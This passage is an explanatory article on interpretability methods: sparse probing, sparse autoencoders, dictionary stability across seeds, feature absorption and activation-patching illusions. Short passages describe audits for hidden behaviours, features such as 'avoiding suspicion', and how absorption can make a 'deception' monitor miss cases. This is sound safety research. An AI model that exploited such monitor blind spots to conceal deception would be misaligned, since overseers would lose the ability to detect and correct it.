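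Choosing the neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, so a single layer has about 92 billion possible sets of three. The quickest shortcut is to compare each neuron's average activation on examples with and without the property, and keep the k neurons with the largest difference. A slower method searches for the provably best set, but the researchers had to limit it to 50 candidate neurons and one minute per search.

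### "Social security"

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Social security" is two tokens, and the model has to combine them because the phrase's meaning is not simply the sum of "social" and "security". Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such phrases and collected about 168,000 short passages. A fifth ended in one of the phrases, and the rest ended in a pair that shared only one word with a phrase, such as "national security". The probes used the activations at the last token.

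On this test, many single neurons identified their phrase almost perfectly, which looked like a local code. The researchers then recorded the same neurons on 300 million tokens of varied text and found that each responded to a huge range of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the beginning of a longer name. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have wrongly concluded that the neuron detected just those German words.

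For "social security", the researchers found three neurons in one layer that all responded to the phrase and mostly ignored its two words in other pairings. Each neuron also had unrelated triggers, some of which activated it more strongly than the phrase did. But the unrelated triggers differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. These invented numbers show why:

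| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Unrelated phrase A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Unrelated phrase C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| "social" with another word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No threshold on a single neuron works, because something unrelated also drives each neuron above 3, but a threshold of 8 on their sum does work. This is a set code, and it has the weakness of set codes with graded activations: an unrelated phrase that drove just one neuron to 10 would pass the threshold. Such cases were evidently rare in the text that Gurnee and colleagues examined.

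Shared neurons are unusually good at representing phrases. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so a layer never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at once. This avoids the problem in the counting argument about the coloured shapes, where a layer's capacity fell sharply once two features could occur together. Phrases are also either present or absent, so the model does not need to distinguish a weak "social security" from a strong one.

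The weights provide some independent support for the idea that features share neurons. To respond to two words together but not to either alone, a neuron needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, like the AND neuron that subtracts 1 from x + y. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the MLP layers, where they expected models to assemble tokens into phrases. They call the evidence suggestive because something other than shared neurons could produce the same pattern.

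### Accuracy with one to eight neurons

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). A perfect probe scores 1. The next table averages the scores over all the models and properties, not just the phrases, and uses the best layer in each case.

| Neurons (k) | Chosen at random | Largest mean difference | Search for the best set |
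|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.902 |

On average, one well-chosen neuron achieves most of the score, and adding seven more raises it by only about 0.07. But the scores differ widely between properties, and some of the single-neuron scores are misleadingly high, so the average doesn't show that most properties have nearly their own neuron.

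Some properties come close to a local code. In the smallest model, fixing one neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The researchers also looked for a single neuron that indicates false statements but found none. Their probes for false statements became more accurate as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%.

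The scores are misleadingly high because of the choice of counterexamples. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text. Most of its other activations came from section headings, which are so rare in a random sample of tokens that they barely affected the score. The phrase neurons' scores have the same problem, because their test contained only pairs that shared a word with the phrase.

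A probe scoring low with one neuron and high with three doesn't prove that neurons are sharing features, either. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers. A model could have one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football, each with a single clear meaning. A probe would need all three, but this would be composition, as in the code with separate neurons for colours and shapes. The phrases are better evidence for superposition because the researchers also saw what else each neuron responded to.

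The smallest set of neurons that can identify a phrase may also be much smaller than the set the model uses. For each phrase, between one and five neurons usually stood out, but all 50 of the best neurons in a layer scored well individually. They outperformed 50 random directions, so the neuron axes carry meaning here. The model may use more neurons than a probe needs because a later layer has to read the phrase with little noise. Adding neurons widens the gap between the true phrase and possible false alarms, even after the probe stops making mistakes.

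### A dictionary learned without labels

Sparse probing can find only the properties researchers think to look for, and it needs labelled examples of each one. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried to find the combinations without choosing the properties in advance. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

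They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the 512 activations from a larger list of learned patterns. Their main dictionary had 4,096 entries. If x is the vector of 512 activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x′ = Df + b

The autoencoder first subtracts a learned baseline, the vector b. The encoder E turns the remainder into 4,096 sums, and adding the biases c and applying the ReLU sets most of these to zero. The resulting vector, f, gives how strongly each dictionary feature is active. The decoder D has a column of 512 numbers for each feature, which gives that feature's direction across the neurons. The autoencoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds b back to get the reconstruction, x′.

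Training minimises the average of

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activation in the dictionary, weighted by the constant λ. Every column of D has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long.

The penalty sets weak entries to exactly zero and shrinks strong ones slightly. Suppose an input is exactly s times one dictionary direction, and only that direction's entry, f, is active. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. If s is less than λ/2, the best value of f is zero.

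### Why sparsity makes combinations separable

Infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 strengths fit the same 512 activations, but sparsity rules out almost all of them. In the two-neuron example with P (3:1), Q (1:3) and R (1:1), the activations (4, 4) could come from either R alone or P and Q together.

When each direction has length 1, R alone reproduces (4, 4) with a strength of 5.66. P and Q each need a strength of 3.16, for a total of 6.32. Both explanations fit perfectly, but R alone has the lower penalty, so the autoencoder uses R. That is wrong when P and Q really occur together, but it will usually be right if they rarely do.

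This assumes the directions are already known, but sparsity also helps to find them. If P, Q and R mostly occur one at a time, a plot of the two activations shows points along three lines from the origin. A dictionary with one entry on each line can reconstruct most inputs with a single active entry. If an entry lies slightly off its line, the autoencoder either uses a second entry or reconstructs the input less accurately, and both raise the loss. Training therefore turns the entry towards the line. If the three concepts constantly occurred together in varying amounts, the points would fill the region between the lines for P and Q, and the plot would not show R's direction.

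The encoder and decoder need different weights because the decoder stores a feature's direction, while the encoder stores something closer to its detector. P's direction, for example, is (3, 1), but the sum that detects P and ignores Q is 3a − b. Bricken and colleagues saw this difference in their dictionary, where the encoder weights of similar features tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between them. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

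A more powerful search could recover sparse combinations more accurately than one weighted sum and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues avoided such a search because it might extract features in the activations that the model can't use, since a transformer's own layers can't carry out an elaborate search. An encoder built like an MLP layer should find roughly what another layer could find.

### Arabic script in 512 neurons

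Training used 8 billion activation vectors. Of the 4,096 entries, 168 were never active on 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million and behaved oddly. The researchers excluded both groups and examined several of the others in detail. Entry 3450 responds to Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Persian or Urdu.

Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would probably not suspect that the model has such a feature. When the researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, Arabic script appeared for only one neuron, in a single example, and 18 of that neuron's other examples were in English. The neuron whose activity best matched entry 3450 responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. It was also the best match for a separate Hebrew entry. Since a passage is rarely in two scripts,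 the scripts can share neurons with little confusion, just as phrases can.

Of the 512 weights in the entry's direction, 27 have a magnitude of at least 0.1. If the direction were spread evenly over all the neurons, each weight would have a magnitude of 0.044. Those 27 account for at least 27% of the squared length. The three weights with the largest magnitudes are all negative. A neuron with a ReLU can't have a negative activation, so a negative weight means that Arabic script lowers the neuron's activation below the level that the baseline and other features would give it. The entry is a ratio code that includes this reduced activity, which a list of active neurons would not show.

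To test how specific the entry is, Bricken and colleagues used each token's characters to estimate how likely it was to belong to Arabic script. Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. Their share was 25% where the entry was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5, so weak activations are poor evidence of Arabic script.

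Entry 3450 also misses some Arabic text. In five examples, it did not respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic entry was active in exactly those places. The model often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and entry 3450 usually responds only to the second. The dictionary therefore spreads what people would consider one concept across several entries. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between entry 3450 and the character-based score was 0.74.

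The autoencoder learns only from activations, so a dictionary feature might describe the text without affecting the model's predictions. To check this, the researchers subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution, its activation times its direction, from the 512 neurons and let the model finish its computation. Predictions of Arabic tokens became worse, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model then generated text that matched their interpretation of the feature. Since the autoencoder was not trained on the model's outputs, these results are good evidence that the feature's direction affects the model's predictions.

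### Features and neurons compared blind

The researchers chose Arabic script, an easy case, because they could check it automatically. To judge typical entries, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a mixture of neurons and dictionary features without knowing which was which. Jermyn rated how confident, specific and consistent each interpretation was, on a scale from 0 to 14. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest responses.

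The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median dictionary feature scored 12. The sample was small (412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons), and the only judge was one of the paper's authors. The gap between features and neurons was narrower in an automated test. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, and a language model used the explanation to pick out the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely. The picks were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

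The neurons' score of 0 is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's 2026 estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role. The models differ greatly in size, and a layer of 512 neurons has far less room to give each concept its own neuron. The methods also differ. Cammarata's figure depends on the threshold for weak activations, while Jermyn's test treated weak and strong activations equally.

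A dictionary could also produce tidy entries just because language is tidy. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its entries each responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The richer entries in the original dictionary therefore depend on what the model learned.

When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the main dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 entries, it kept 94.5%.

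Nanda's replication also measured how many neurons a dictionary feature uses. One neuron was enough to explain 4% of the features well, and between two and ten neurons explained another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread across many neurons, which Nanda found surprising. The three neurons for "social security" don't necessarily contradict this, because a phrase may be readable from three neurons and still affect hundreds. Sparse probing is a search for the fewest neurons that can identify a phrase, whereas a dictionary direction describes the feature's whole contribution to the layer.

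### Claude 3 Sonnet: directions without neurons

The obvious worry about these results was that they came from a tiny model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, the largest with 33.6 million entries:

| Dictionary entries | Inactive on 10 million tokens | Entries in use |
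|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active for a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet take their input from the residual stream halfway through the model instead of from the neurons of an MLP layer. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also contains the outputs of all the earlier layers, added together, which in theory helps with features spread over several layers.

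In the 512-neuron model, a column of the decoder lists how much each neuron contributes to a feature. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a column lists the feature's coordinates in the residual stream, and the choice of coordinate system is largely a matter of convention. Anthropic compares features to words and neurons to the letters that spell them, but in the Sonnet dictionaries the letters are these coordinates rather than neurons.

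Anthropic's public summary doesn't make this change clear. It describes features as patterns of neurons and bases the distance between two features on which neurons are in their patterns. The paper itself measures the cosine between the features' directions in the residual stream. The Alcatraz feature is a neighbour of the Golden Gate Bridge feature because their directions are similar, but this doesn't establish that the two features use the same MLP neurons.

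Templeton and colleagues checked whether single neurons could account for the dictionary's features. They compared the activity of each feature in a random sample from the smallest dictionary with that of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they inspected a random set of these best matches, the neuron's examples had almost nothing in common with the feature's.

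So most of these features aren't copies of a single neuron. The test doesn't show which combination of neurons produces them, or whether a few neurons would be enough. The dictionary doesn't trace features back to neurons either. One could look for the neurons whose output weights push the residual stream along a feature's direction, but many layers can contribute, including attention layers, which move information between tokens.

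The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known entry. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs, although the autoencoder learned only from text.

To test its effect, the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation while Claude answered questions. Claude would usually say it had no physical form when asked about it. With the feature held high, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. The researchers had interpreted the feature only from the inputs that activate it, so these answers are some further evidence for their interpretation. But the feature is never this active in normal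 use, so the experiment shows how the feature can change the output and is weaker evidence about how much it contributes to an ordinary answer.

### How laboratories used dictionaries in 2026

By 2026, developers were using sparse autoencoders to examine models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, lists dictionary features among the practical tools used in its alignment assessment. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained an autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers found the features that affected a particular output by using gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly.

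*AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods, gives dictionary features to an AI agent that investigates the models. The agent's tool runs Llama 3.3 70B on 50 prompts and uses a dictionary from the company Goodfire to convert the activations at layer 50 into features. It keeps the 50 strongest features at each token, which is too many to be useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the features' written explanations to discard those that concern only syntax or other low-level details, and drops tokens whose features do not form a coherent group, before the tool passes the rest to the agent.

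The developers of the Qwen models released their own dictionaries as open tools called *Qwen-Scope*. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* describes the release, which contains 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models. The autoencoders read the residual stream at every layer and keep only the 50 or 100 strongest entries for each token. This fixes the number of active entries, whereas the penalty in Bricken and colleagues' loss only encourages a small number. The developers used the dictionaries to steer outputs and to detect toxic text with an F1 score above 0.90. They also used the dictionaries in training, which halved the models' tendency to switch between languages.

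## When two dictionaries disagree about the same model

A dictionary feature is a hypothesis about what a model represents. One way to test it is to train a second autoencoder on the same activations, starting from different random weights, and look for the same feature there. If the feature reflects something in the model, the second dictionary should contain it too, but in practice many features do not recur.

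### The same data, a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two 32,768-entry autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

Dictionary entries have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once on the decoder weights, which give its direction. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold allows angles of up to 46 degrees, but it is well above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest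 of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.15.

By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their entries, and longer training increased the fraction.

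Many of the unshared entries looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable patterns that another run would have found.

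### What recurs and what does not

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that suitable architectures can achieve high consistency. They report a score of 0.80, but this is an average similarity between matched entries, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. If three quarters of the entries matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2, the average would also be 0.80.

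The most detailed study is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which compares 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry in one dictionary, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. Most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the type of autoencoder made a large difference:

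| Type of autoencoder | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Entries in at least 95% of runs | Entries in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps only the k strongest entries) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing stable entries also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers used this ratio because unstable entries are active less often. Explanations of unstable entries mentioned a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

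Two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space even when their individual entries differ. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using 100 invented features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When many directions crowd into a plane, different sets of entries can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the seed influences which set training finds. The unstable entries for GPT-2 also differed between runs but spanned much the same subspace. The researchers caution that this explanation may not account for every unstable entry.

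Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that entries with similar directions also respond to the same text. The median correlation between the activations of matched entries was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement also depended heavily on how many entries could be active at once. In TopK autoencoders trained on the same model, Pythia-70m, 64% of entries were stable when the limit was 64, but only 3% were when it was 256. Most entries in the second case hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

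### Whether larger dictionaries find smaller units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries disagree because they are too small, and whether a large enough one would list the model's basic units. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed.

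Inserting an entry unlike anything in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so the entry carried information that dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Inserting an entry similar to an existing one usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. The researchers had to replace the existing entries with these similar ones rather than add them.

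Some of the swapped entries were finer versions of a broad one, a pattern called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary. But other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries from a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those entries.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a six-entry dictionary can describe a blue square with two active entries. A nine-entry dictionary can have one entry for each combination, so a blue square takes only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, which amounts to Thorpe's local code. Someone reading that dictionary would conclude that the model has a unit for blue squares, although the model composes them from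 "blue" and "square".

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their larger dictionaries. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 entries. For example, it broke the direction for Albert Einstein into entries including scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original entry out of five 73% of the time. The decomposition is incomplete, explaining only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, the evidence suggests that a larger dictionary adds missing information and finer distinctions without necessarily reaching more basic units.

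### The letter S and the word "short"

Splitting does little harm if the parts are easy to recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one entry for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Using both recovers the general feature. They also described a less visible problem they call absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a narrower feature represents instead.

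Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" with two directions at right angles. The word "sun" activates only the first, while "short" activates both. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| Word | Activations | Dictionary with separate features | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | S entry at 1 | S entry at 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | S entry at 1, "short" entry at 1 | "short" entry at 1.41 |

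In the second dictionary, the "short" entry points along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), so it includes the direction for S. The total activation for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. Since "short" always starts with S, the dictionary never needs an entry for "short" alone. Anyone who looks at the S entry's examples will see "sun", "sand" and "seven" and label the entry "starts with S", even though it does not respond to "short".

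Chanin and colleagues found this case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Entry 6510 detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where entry 1085 was active instead. The direction of entry 1085 was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for S as the direction of entry 6510 was. But entry 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting entry 1085 to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the entry, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore had the information that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary represented it as part of the entry for "short".

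The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, the Arabic-script entry was inactive on the prefix "al-" wherever another Arabic entry was active, which fits the same pattern. Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring, because a feature labelled "deception" could miss any kind of deception that has its own entry. Newer designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) are meant to learn the hierarchy of general and narrow features explicitly.

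### What dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, increasing the dictionary size from 768 to 98,304 entries reduced the mean squared error by only 58%.

A dictionary can score well on explained variance, the usual measure, and still miss much of what is in the activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of that variance, and the dictionaries reproduced that direction almost perfectly. They left 33.0% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. Across the models tested, this share ranged from 12% to 33%.

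Adding entries may not capture all of this remainder. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it cannot. A new autoencoder trained on the second part reconstructed its input less well, and its features were harder to interpret.

However, a third of the variance may account for more or less than a third of the effect on the model's predictions. The autoencoders in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than standard ones, but their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better when substituted for the activations of several layers at once.

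### Edits that open an unused pathway

Researchers can avoid dictionaries by choosing a direction themselves or by training one to have a particular effect. They often test the direction with activation patching, in which they run the model on one input while replacing part of its activations with values from another. If the output changes as expected, the direction seems to carry the property they are looking for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the output can change as expected even when the model does not normally use that direction.

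Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. Neurons 1 and 3 both receive the input, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so only neuron 3 normally affects it. The researchers then patched along a direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. For inputs of 1 and 5, the edit changes the sum of these two neurons from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each:

| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the edit | Output weight |
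|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 | |

The output changes to 5, as if the input had been 5, although neuron 3 has not changed. The edit creates a working pathway by joining neuron 1, which differs between the two inputs but has no connection to the output, with neuron 2, which is connected to the output but is normally constant.

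Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, so the correct completion is "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, but patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with an effect of 140.7% in full and 127.5% for the connected part. (Above 100%, the preference reverses on average.)

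Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are a property of distributed representations, and that the test would also rule out good explanations. In the copying network, they split neuron 3's direction into connected and disconnected parts. Patching the connected part raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

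That result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues left the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. At length 1, the output is 5, so neuron 3 passes the test. But in this network, the test can't distinguish neuron 3 from the direction combining neurons 1 and 2, which also passes because the network has a single output and therefore only one connected direction.

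Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction made the model prefer the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one answer, so a shift of about half the log odds is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer. They accept that rotating the axes in the copying network can swap the "real" and "illusory" directions, but argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

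In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing a direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In one example, a trained direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's answer on movie reviews three times as far as the whole state did. The training objective had rewarded ever larger effects. Training directions to match the effect of the full input instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

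This comparison would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, where patching the whole layer had no such effect, but not the direction in the copying network, where the part and the whole have the same effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison measures how much of the effect the network produces without a trained direction, but they say it does not settle whether an extra effect is an illusion.

### What a second dictionary can confirm

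An entry that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be due to chance in the dictionary's starting weights. A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports this. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries recurred, although automated explanations could still score well. Good reconstruction is weaker evidence against chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries whose directions stayed close to their random starting values matched fully trained ones on some measures.

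An entry can recur across dictionaries without being a basic unit of the model, because every training run can share the same bias. For example, the sparsity objective causes absorption, so an entry for words starting with S could miss "short" in one dictionary after another.

Causal tests provide different evidence, because researchers can test a direction on the model without the dictionary that suggested it. Subtracting the Arabic-script feature made the small transformer worse at predicting Arabic, and that result would hold even if no other dictionary contained the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient to produce it and specific to it, and reporting how stable the feature is across seeds.

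*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work in which ordinary logistic regression detected known properties better than probes built on dictionary features, and prompting steered models better than dictionary features did. These comparisons favour simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. A dictionary can still help researchers find properties that nobody had thought to label.

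Instability is also partly fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the entries most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable entries than a standard dictionary and explained nearly as much variance.

Claims that a direction affects a model's output, or that a region of activation space carries certain information, can therefore hold even when the dictionary changes. Claims about a particular entry are safer if the entry recurs across dictionaries and passes causal tests. A missing or inactive entry is poor evidence that the model lacks a concept, since another dictionary may include the concept or represent it with different entries. The number of entries also doesn't show how many concepts the model has. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had more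 than ten times as many entries in use as their smallest, though both were trained on the same layer.

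## Curve angles and character counts: reading a quantity from neighbouring units

A feature such as Arabic script is mostly either present or absent, whereas an angle or a length can take any value in a range. Instead of giving every value its own unit, a network can cover the range with a few units that respond to overlapping ranges of values. The set of active units then gives the approximate value, and the ratio of their activations gives the exact one, so the code is partly a set code and partly a ratio code. Researchers have closely studied two such codes, one made of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 and the other of dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

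### Reading a value between two units

A tuning curve shows a unit's average activation at each value of a quantity. Suppose three units have tuning curves that peak at 30, 45 and 60 characters. Each curve falls in a straight line from 1 at its own peak to 0 at the neighbouring peaks.

| Character count | Unit 30 | Unit 45 | Unit 60 | Weighted average of the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 40 |
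| 40, at double strength | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50 |
| 30 and 45 together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 37.5 |

Unit 45 has the same activation at 40 and at 50, so its neighbours' activations are needed to tell the two counts apart. The value is the average of the units' peaks, weighted by their activations. For a count of 40, this is (0.33 × 30 + 0.67 × 45) / (0.33 + 0.67), or about 40. Dividing by the total activation removes the effect of overall strength, as it does for the cones' responses to a dim and a bright light.

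The bottom row shows that the method fails when two nearby values occur together, because they look like a single value between them. This can happen with curve angles, since a patch of an image can contain two curves, but not with position in a line of text, since a token has only one position.

Many tuning curves are bell-shaped, which makes the weighted average slightly wrong. If the curves are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 characters, a count of 40 gives activations of 0.61 for unit 30 and 0.88 for unit 45, and the weighted average is 38.9. The logarithm of the ratio gives the exact value:

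x = m + s² ln(a₂/a₁) / d

Here m is the midpoint between the two peaks, d is the distance between them and s is the standard deviation. The result is 37.5 + 100 × 0.375 / 15 = 40.

### Curve detectors in an image model

InceptionV1 is a 2014 network that classifies photographs. Ten neurons in its layer 3b respond to curves, each most strongly at a different orientation. The researchers who described these neurons in 2020 expected to study them for a week but spent months.

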